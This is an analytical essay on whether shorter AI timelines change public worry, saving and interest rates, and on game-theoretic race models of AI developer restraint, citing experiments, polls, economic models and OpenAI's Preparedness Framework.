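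How much trust a forecaster loses after a missed forecast should depend on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, and that flat predictions come true 80% of the time for a reliable forecaster and 10% for an alarmist. If the forecaster says superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is reliable should fall from 50% to 18%. Now suppose the forecaster had given only a 30% chance, and that events given that chance happen 30% of the time for a reliable forecaster and 5% for an alarmist. After the same miss, the listener's confidence should fall only to 42%. But a listener who saw only a headline giving the year will judge the forecaster as if the prediction had been flat.

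## Whether shorter timelines make people worry about AI and act

Some people who publicise short timelines hope that a nearer date will make the public worry about superintelligence and demand action. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. People learn that forecasts have shortened.
2. They believe the new forecasts.
3. Believing them makes people more worried.
4. The extra worry leads people to support regulation or to change what they do.

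A shorter forecast can lead very few people to act even if only a moderate share drops out at each step, because the proportions multiply. If 60% of the public hear about the forecast, half of those believe it, 40% of the believers become more worried, and a quarter of the newly worried act, then only 3% of the public acts.

### What people hear

Most Americans get some information about AI, mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI. But people can follow AI news without knowing that forecasts have moved, or in which direction. For example, in January 2026 newspapers ran misleading stories about a delay in the AI Futures Project's dates. In April the group moved its dates earlier, but someone who had seen only the January stories would still have thought the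 danger was receding.

### An experiment that varied the date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. Each forecast described experts who thought AI and robots could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

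Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

| Comparison | Worry about job loss | Support for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer date or later date | Generally no higher with the nearer date | Generally no higher with the nearer date |
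| Any date or no forecast | Higher with a date | No difference |
| 2060 or no forecast | Significantly higher with 2060 | – |
| 2026 or 2030, or no forecast | No significant difference | – |

Reading a forecast of job losses made people somewhat more worried, but a near date did not worry them more than a distant one. (In its press release, UC Merced also wrote that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the paper's abstract.)

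Oddly, only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could also be chance, since three independent comparisons would have a 14% probability of producing at least one significant result even if none of the texts had any effect. All three texts may instead have raised worry by a similar small amount, with only one measured increase reaching significance, which would fit the combined result.

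The experiment is much weaker evidence about what happens when people *believe* a nearer date, because few participants seem to have believed one. The texts did not meaningfully change how soon participants expected job losses. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the 2026 text convinced one reader in ten, and those readers became much more worried, by 0.8 standard deviations, the group's average would rise by only 0.08, which the experiment would probably not detect.

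The argument therefore first fails at its second premise. Stating a date in a short text had little effect, at least on these participants. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace workers across the professions by 2026 had good reason to doubt it. A similar experiment on superintelligence today could have a different result, because two years of watching AI improve might persuade people more than a paragraph would, and because superintelligence is a different danger from job losses.

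### Warnings about catastrophe

Other experiments have varied the danger described to participants instead of the arrival date. Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

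*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, reports that the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about current harms. It adds that governments and funders might still neglect current harms, since the experiments measured only individuals' concern. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes likewise concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

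These results support part of the third premise, because a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe. They don't show that a nearer catastrophe would worry people more. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, but the two differ in more than timing. Extinction is speculative, whereas biased decisions already happen, and people may find it easier to imagine an unfair loan refusal than the end of humanity.

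The same problem affects research by campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They think people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, moving the expected arrival of superintelligence from 2045 to 2028 might not increase public pressure much, because most people would still have trouble connecting it to anything they know.

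### From worry to support for policy

In the 2023 American survey that also asked when superintelligence would arrive, people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

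Worry is only one influence on support for AI regulation, though. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. So a person who becomes more worried may still oppose a new law because they think the existing one is strict enough or don't trust the government to write a better one.

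In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the forecasts taken together raised worry but not support for any policy. The experiment was too small for this to be strong evidence against the fourth premise. If the forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry added 0.3 to support for a policy, support would rise by 0.03. Even with the three forecast groups combined, the experiment could reliably detect only increases of about 0.13 or more.

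### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2025, though the size of the change depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and Fox News have repeated earlier questions. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports another of Quinnipiac's results.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Source |
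|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | Bloomberg Law |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | +10 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 | Gallup |
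| I am extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (December 2025) | +7 | Fox News |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 | Pew Research Center |

Pew's change is small enough to be chance. Some of Quinnipiac's increase on education probably came from people who previously had no opinion, since the share who didn't answer or didn't know fell from 15% to 9%.

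Shorter timelines are a poor explanation for the rise in concern between Quinnipiac's two polls, because the best-known forecasts mostly moved later over that period. The AI Futures Project pushed back its coding dates, and Metaculus's median for general AI also moved later. Concern did not rise because the public was following the forecasters, but timelines could still explain the rise if people were listening to company leaders, who often gave earlier dates.

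By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. In a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

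Three years earlier, in August 2023, 72% of the American voters polled already wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The questions differ, so the 72% and the 64% don't show that support has fallen, but they also aren't evidence that three more years of AI progress made slowing down more popular.

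Wording matters for stronger measures too. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. CBS News found a year later that Americans did not want to stop development. Opinion may have changed, but a temporary pause with a safety condition also sounds more reasonable than stopping development. The institute had also campaigned for a pause.

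These polls can't isolate the effect of timelines because too much else happened at the same time. During 2026, people heard about security incidents involving AI agents, and leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown. Because these leaders profit from AI, their warnings were a reason to worry regardless of the dates they gave. People also became more afraid for their jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

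Age differences also fit the argument badly. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60. In the 2024 Swedish survey, however, younger people gave later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence than older people did. The countries and questions differ, but if nearer dates were the main cause of concern, one would expect the more worried age group to give earlier dates.

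A better test would use a survey that was already under way when a major forecast changed. For example, a pollster working in early November 2026 could compare people interviewed just before METR published its study of Anthropic with those interviewed just after. Most other news would be the same for both groups. The study might still worry people for reasons other than the changed forecast, such as its finding that AI was speeding up its own development.

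### Whether worry brings the date closer

As with climate change, worry could be the reason the danger seems close, rather than the result. Someone who already fears AI may remember the alarming forecasts and conclude that superintelligence is close.

Suppose 100 people all expect superintelligence in 2045. A frightening film then makes 50 of them worried, and 20 of the worried people start following AI news and change their date to 2030. In a survey, all 20 people who expect superintelligence in 2030 would be worried, compared with only 30 of the 80 who still expect it in 2045. It would look as if a near date causes worry, although the film caused all of it.

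Researchers could test whether worry about AI leads people to expect superintelligence sooner by making a small change to Hoes and Gilardi's design. They could show a random half of a sample the study's existing headlines, which raise concern about catastrophe, and then ask everyone when they expect superintelligence. If the half who saw the headlines gave earlier dates, worry would explain at least some of the link between worry and shorter timelines. The headlines would have to avoid any hint about dates, or people might repeat what they had read.

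### Votes, careers and protest

People can tell a pollster they want a slowdown without doing anything about it. Their actions are a better sign of how seriously they take the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, though actions are also harder to interpret.

AI has become an election issue, but voters have no obvious way to vote for restraint. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, yet few people thought either major party had an advantage on the issue. Data centres featured in several major races before the midterm elections, but a voter can oppose a local data centre because of its electricity use without having a view on superintelligence. Some people also doubt that they can do anything. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the pollsters that he couldn't control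 where AI was going.

People who work in AI have more influence, and many of them expect dramatic change soon. In the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the journalist describes asking AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea. They kept building AI, some because they were optimistic about it or thought it was inevitable, and some to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms. Shorter timelines give that last group a reason to work harder on AI.

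A short timeline can contribute to someone's decision to give up a job at an AI company, as it did when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but one case can't show how often this happens. Newspapers report on researchers who resign publicly, not on colleagues who hold the same beliefs and stay. To measure the effect, someone would need to record employees' timelines in advance and then see who left.

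A new forecast may change little for activists because they have already decided to act. The leader of PauseAI US, who protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on frontier AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most timeline updates don't affect what people should do. A plan that depends on every small change in the forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing, though good estimates can still help with planning and outreach.

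This suggests that a revised forecast matters mainly when it brings the expected date close enough that someone starts to act. For example, a person who would join a campaign against any danger expected before 2040 could be moved to join if their forecast changed from 2050 to 2035, but a change from 2032 to 2029 would make no difference. So large revisions among people who now think superintelligence is far off should have more effect than small ones among people who already expect it soon.

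### Saving and interest rates

Financial decisions can reveal beliefs that people don't report in surveys, because people lose money if they act on a wrong forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have little reason to save for 2040 if they expect to be far richer by then, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If enough people expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up.

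Economists call the simplest version of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

In this equation, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. The table sets ρ to 1% and γ to 1 for illustration. The 30% comes from Chow and colleagues, who define safe transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

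| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Safe transformative AI | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Dangerous AI and ordinary growth | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Interest rates would rise even if investors weren't certain of rapid growth. In the same example, a 10% chance of 30% growth next year would raise the one-year rate from 3% to about 5%.

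In the original version of their argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Either way, investors as a whole were not acting as if it were near.

Later research makes this conclusion less secure, because it is unclear which way interest rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. More of the same goods makes extra money less valuable, but new goods can make it more valuable. If AI might produce a treatment that adds decades to life, people could have a strong reason to save for it.

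People might also save more to compete with each other. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect whoever has more wealth to control more of the future AI workforce. Each household saves heavily to avoid falling behind, but their relative positions stay the same. Saving rises along with interest rates in the model, whereas Chow and colleagues expect saving to fall as rates rise. The households' motive resembles the fear of a permanent underclass that Sun describes.

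A newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca predicts that interest rates could fall. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate in his model drops to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca advises caution about using long-term bond yields to infer when markets expect transformative AI.

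Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied changes in US government bond yields, rather than their level, around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Under their model, the releases led investors to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. These outcomes include both extinction and unlimited abundance, which can't be told apart from bond prices because savings would be useless in either case.

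The fall in yields suggests that investors pay attention to AI news, but it doesn't show that they expect transformative AI to be far away. Prices respond to surprises, so a model that is impressive but slightly worse than investors hoped could lower yields even if they still expect rapid progress. With only 15 events in two years, other economic news could have affected the average. Yields also began to fall before the releases, perhaps because some outside experts had early access to the models.

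Interest rates also combine the decisions of everyone who saves or borrows, and wealthy investors affect them far more than ordinary households do. A survey that asked people both when they expect superintelligence and how much they pay into their pensions would test more directly whether shorter timelines change behaviour. It would also need to ask the reasons for their contributions, since people who expect the same date might save less because they think AI will make everyone rich, or more because they think it will take their jobs.

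## Why competition can make developers unwilling to restrain themselves

The companies building AI have far more influence over when superintelligence arrives than voters or savers do. A developer that grew worried as the date approached could test its models for longer, delay a release or stop training. But if its rivals carried on, it would fall behind them without delaying superintelligence by much. In July 2026 the leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

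### Forms of self-regulation

Self-regulation means that developers set limits for themselves, alone or jointly, when the law doesn't require them to. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry, King and Lenox define it more narrowly as companies joining together to adopt a standard code of conduct, in order to avoid a common threat or provide a common good. The wider definition suits AI better because some AI companies have also set limits on their own.

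| Form of restraint | Invented example | If a rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | A company won't release a model until it passes the company's own safety tests | The company keeps its limit and loses ground |
| Conditional promise | A company will pause for six months if its two closest rivals do | The promise lapses |
| Joint agreement | Three companies agree not to train a model above a certain size for a year | The other two can complain or leave, but may have no way to punish the rival |
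| Support for law | A company lobbies for a licensing rule that would bind every developer | If the rule has passed, a regulator can fine the rival |

A company may accept a legal limit that it would never adopt alone, because the law binds its rivals too. Supporting such a law is not strictly self-regulation, since legal limits are compulsory. A company may also call for a law that it expects never to pass, which requires it to give up very little.

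Joint agreements to slow AI development also carry legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat them as competitors restricting output or innovation, which could breach the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of this kind, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to the companies arranging it privately.

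Such agreements warrant suspicion. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that regulators fined carmakers for agreeing not to exceed the legal emission standards. Competitors can use an agreement to limit safety as well as to protect it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

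### What restraint costs

Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and it delays a new model by six months to test it. A rival releases a similar model on time, and one subscriber in ten switches. The company loses $20 million a month in revenue, so it can buy fewer chips. Its next model is then later or weaker, and more subscribers leave. Investors may move their money to the rival, and researchers who want to work on the best models may follow.

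If both companies had delayed, few subscribers would have had a reason to switch, so how much a company loses by being cautious depends mostly on what its rivals do. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company cuts safety testing, the others come under pressure to do the same. They all end up investing less in safety than they would like, and none gains much on the others.

Competition can also reward safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that customers reject unsafe products, Loupia reports. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because the public and regulators would turn against them. These pressures should work best on faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their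 files. Customers can't tell whether a model has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would harm them whichever company they paid.

### A game of caution and speed

A hypothetical game shows why two companies that both prefer caution may still choose speed. Each decides whether to be cautious or fast without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

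| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 50 | 10 |
| Company is fast | 72 | 40 |

If its rival is cautious, a company gets 72 by being fast and 50 by being cautious. If its rival is fast, it gets 40 by being fast and 10 by being cautious. Each company therefore does better by being fast whatever the other does, so they end up with 40 each when they could have had 50 each by both being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such situations, also treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas.

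A promise to be cautious doesn't change these payoffs, but repeating the game can make the promise worth keeping. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another, and that each company stays cautious until the other is fast, then is fast forever. Mutual caution is worth 50/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it is worth 72 now and 40 in every later round, or 72 + 40d/(1 − d). Caution is at least as good when

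d ≥ 22/32, or about 0.69.

A company that breaks the arrangement gains 22 immediately and loses 10 in each later round, so caution is worthwhile only if the company expects at least 2.2 more rounds.

Suppose a round is a six-month release cycle and the game ends when somebody builds superintelligence, because the loser can then no longer retaliate. A d of 0.69 means the companies expect the race to last 3.2 rounds, or about 19 months. If they expect it to last five years, d is 0.9 and the threat of retaliation can keep both cautious. If new evidence convinces them that about 15 months remain, d falls to 0.6 and the threat is no longer enough, even though neither company has become greedier or less worried about safety.

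Retaliation works less well if cheating is hard to see. If a company can be fast for two rounds before its rival notices, d must be at least √(22/32), or 0.83, which means an expected race of nearly six rounds. The threat may also not be credible, because permanent retaliation also lowers the retaliating company's payoff by 10 per round.

### When a disaster would hurt everyone

The game so far leaves out the danger that makes people want restraint. Suppose each company would lose L in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. The chance of disaster is zero if both are cautious, 18% if one is fast, and 20% if both are fast.

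If its rival is cautious, a company now prefers caution when L is at least about 122 (50 ≥ 72 − 0.18L). If its rival is fast, the company prefers speed as long as L is no more than 1,500 (40 − 0.2L ≥ 10 − 0.18L). The second limit is high because slowing down when the rival is fast reduces the chance of disaster by only two percentage points.

| Loss from a disaster (L) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
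| Below about 122 | Both fast |
| About 122 to 1,500 | Both cautious, or both fast |
| Above 1,500 | Both cautious |

In the middle range, each company wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after a hare instead. If L is 200, a company should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least 65% likely to be cautious. If L is 500, the threshold falls to 23%. Inspections that show each company what the other is doing could therefore produce restraint without any penalty. Inspections alone would not work in the original one-round game, because a company that knew its rival was cautious would still prefer to be fast.

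A nearer expected date can make caution easier or harder to sustain in this game. Developers who see their own models behaving dangerously may raise their estimate of the loss, L, or of the 18%, and move from the range where only speed is stable into the middle range. But they may also expect a larger prize for the winner, which would raise the 72 and therefore the loss needed to make caution stable.

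Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three ranges in a more realistic model. Two companies continually adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed pace below their top speed. Once the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Both companies race if the risk of disaster is low and pace themselves if it is high, and either outcome is stable if the risk is intermediate. Pacing is easier to sustain when the companies are more patient or safety research is faster, and harder when they see each other's new capabilities only after a delay.

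Pacing in this model can mean that the leader runs some way ahead of safety research and then pauses while the follower races to catch up. The companies count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else. However, the model may overstate how useful pausing is, because it assumes that safety research continues at the same rate whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its own race model and lists it as a limitation.

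*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides developers' incentive to race into impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Even with a perfect agreement between them, companies might move faster than the public would like, because they could still be impatient and ignore harm to outsiders.

### How many rivals, and what they know

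*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first AI is so powerful that only the winner's precautions matter. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

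A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance when safety is μ/(en), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

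| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. But adding teams can reduce the danger if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win.

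Knowledge also makes disaster more likely in this model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level only once. A leader can learn that a rival is close behind, but no team can use what it learns to retaliate. Companies that release models every few months are more like the teams in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if they thought the next training run would decide the race, they would be closer to making a single choice, and openness might then do more harm than good.

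### How soon someone can win

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no dates, but Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) made the length of the race central in *To regulate or not*. Companies earn a little in each round from selling AI products, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In one example, each round's market is worth 4 and the prize is 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and dominates every decision. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so companies care mainly about their current sales.

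In one model of the race, a company can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe companies move s times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, companies tend to imitate the strategies that earn the most. In a short race where s is 1.5, the outcome depends on p.

| Chance of a setback (p) | Better for the companies as a group | Strategy that spreads |
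|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

The lower boundary comes from comparing two safe companies with two unsafe ones. Each pair shares the prize, but the unsafe pair finishes s times as fast, and each unsafe company loses its winnings with probability p. Safety is better for the group if (1 − p)s is less than 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/s.

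Safety can spread only if it also does well against unsafe rivals. Suppose a company is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it plays safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it gets them s times as fast. Playing safe is then the better strategy only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

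At risk levels between the boundaries, competition makes the companies worse off, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed. Adding companies to a short race widens this range until safe behavior no longer spreads at any level of risk, because at least one company is likely to be unsafe and win. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help, because the unsafe company's early lead wins it the prize.

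In Han and colleagues' model, safe companies and those that copy their rivals usually prevail in a long race. They even find cases in which regulators should encourage risk-taking, because companies would otherwise be so careful that they lower their own payoffs. That advice shouldn't be applied to superintelligence, because welfare in the model is the companies' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race.

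Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game, in which each player repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

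In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind has the same effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, those who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe one, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among people who had just made an unsafe move themselves, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to make another. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the experiment supports the idea that people match their rivals more than the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

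### Restraint to head off a law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid stricter government rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) bases its theory of this on what it costs consumers to organise politically. Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 30 but campaigning for it would cost 20, for a net gain of 10. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 11, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public stops campaigning and is slightly better off, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

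If campaigning cost only 5, companies would have to provide more than 25 to prevent the law. If it cost 35, they wouldn't need to do anything. So if public worry about AI made campaigns cheaper or more likely to succeed, it could lead to more self-regulation without any law passing. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic pollution. Companies reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which the study used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

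The threat of a law can push companies to restrain themselves only if the law could take effect before superintelligence arrives. If companies expect superintelligence in 2028 and no binding law before 2030, they have less reason to offer anything to prevent the law.

Voluntary limits can also prevent a law from being passed without giving the public much protection. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Even a weak agreement between all the leading AI developers might reduce pressure for a law in the same way.

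In the invented game, a law would have to impose a penalty of more than 30 for being fast to make caution each company's best choice whatever its rival did. With a penalty between 22 and 30, it would be stable for both companies to be cautious or for both to be fast, so each would still need assurance that the other would be cautious.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation can work without penalties. The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check their reports, and the association had never expelled a member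 for failing to comply.

The researchers used emissions data that 3,606 facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. These facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so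 an AI company could similarly point to progress across its industry without showing that a voluntary code had caused it.

The pattern fits two problems of self-regulation that Lenox (2004) discusses, along with free riding, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers have a reason to join a code that makes them look responsible (adverse selection), and members have a reason to do less than they promised if nobody is checking (moral hazard). Both problems could be worse in AI, because outsiders can measure a chemical release much more easily than a company's contribution to the risk of catastrophe.

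King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that another researcher judged very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Competitors often can't impose such penalties themselves, because antitrust law restricts how far they can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

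## What AI companies did when restraint became costly

OpenAI rewrote its own safety policy in April 2025 to allow for careless rivals, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026, much as the race models would predict. Later in 2026, however, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals to delay theirs, which is harder to explain with those models.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

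OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has decided what the Critical safeguards should be.

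The Critical threshold for self-improvement resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. A model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The clause about rivals applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, provided that:

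- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a careless rival makes the world more dangerous and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI shortened the clause to "we may adjust our requirements" and then listed the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism, which is understandable because a safety rule that loosens when other companies are careless could fail when it is most needed.

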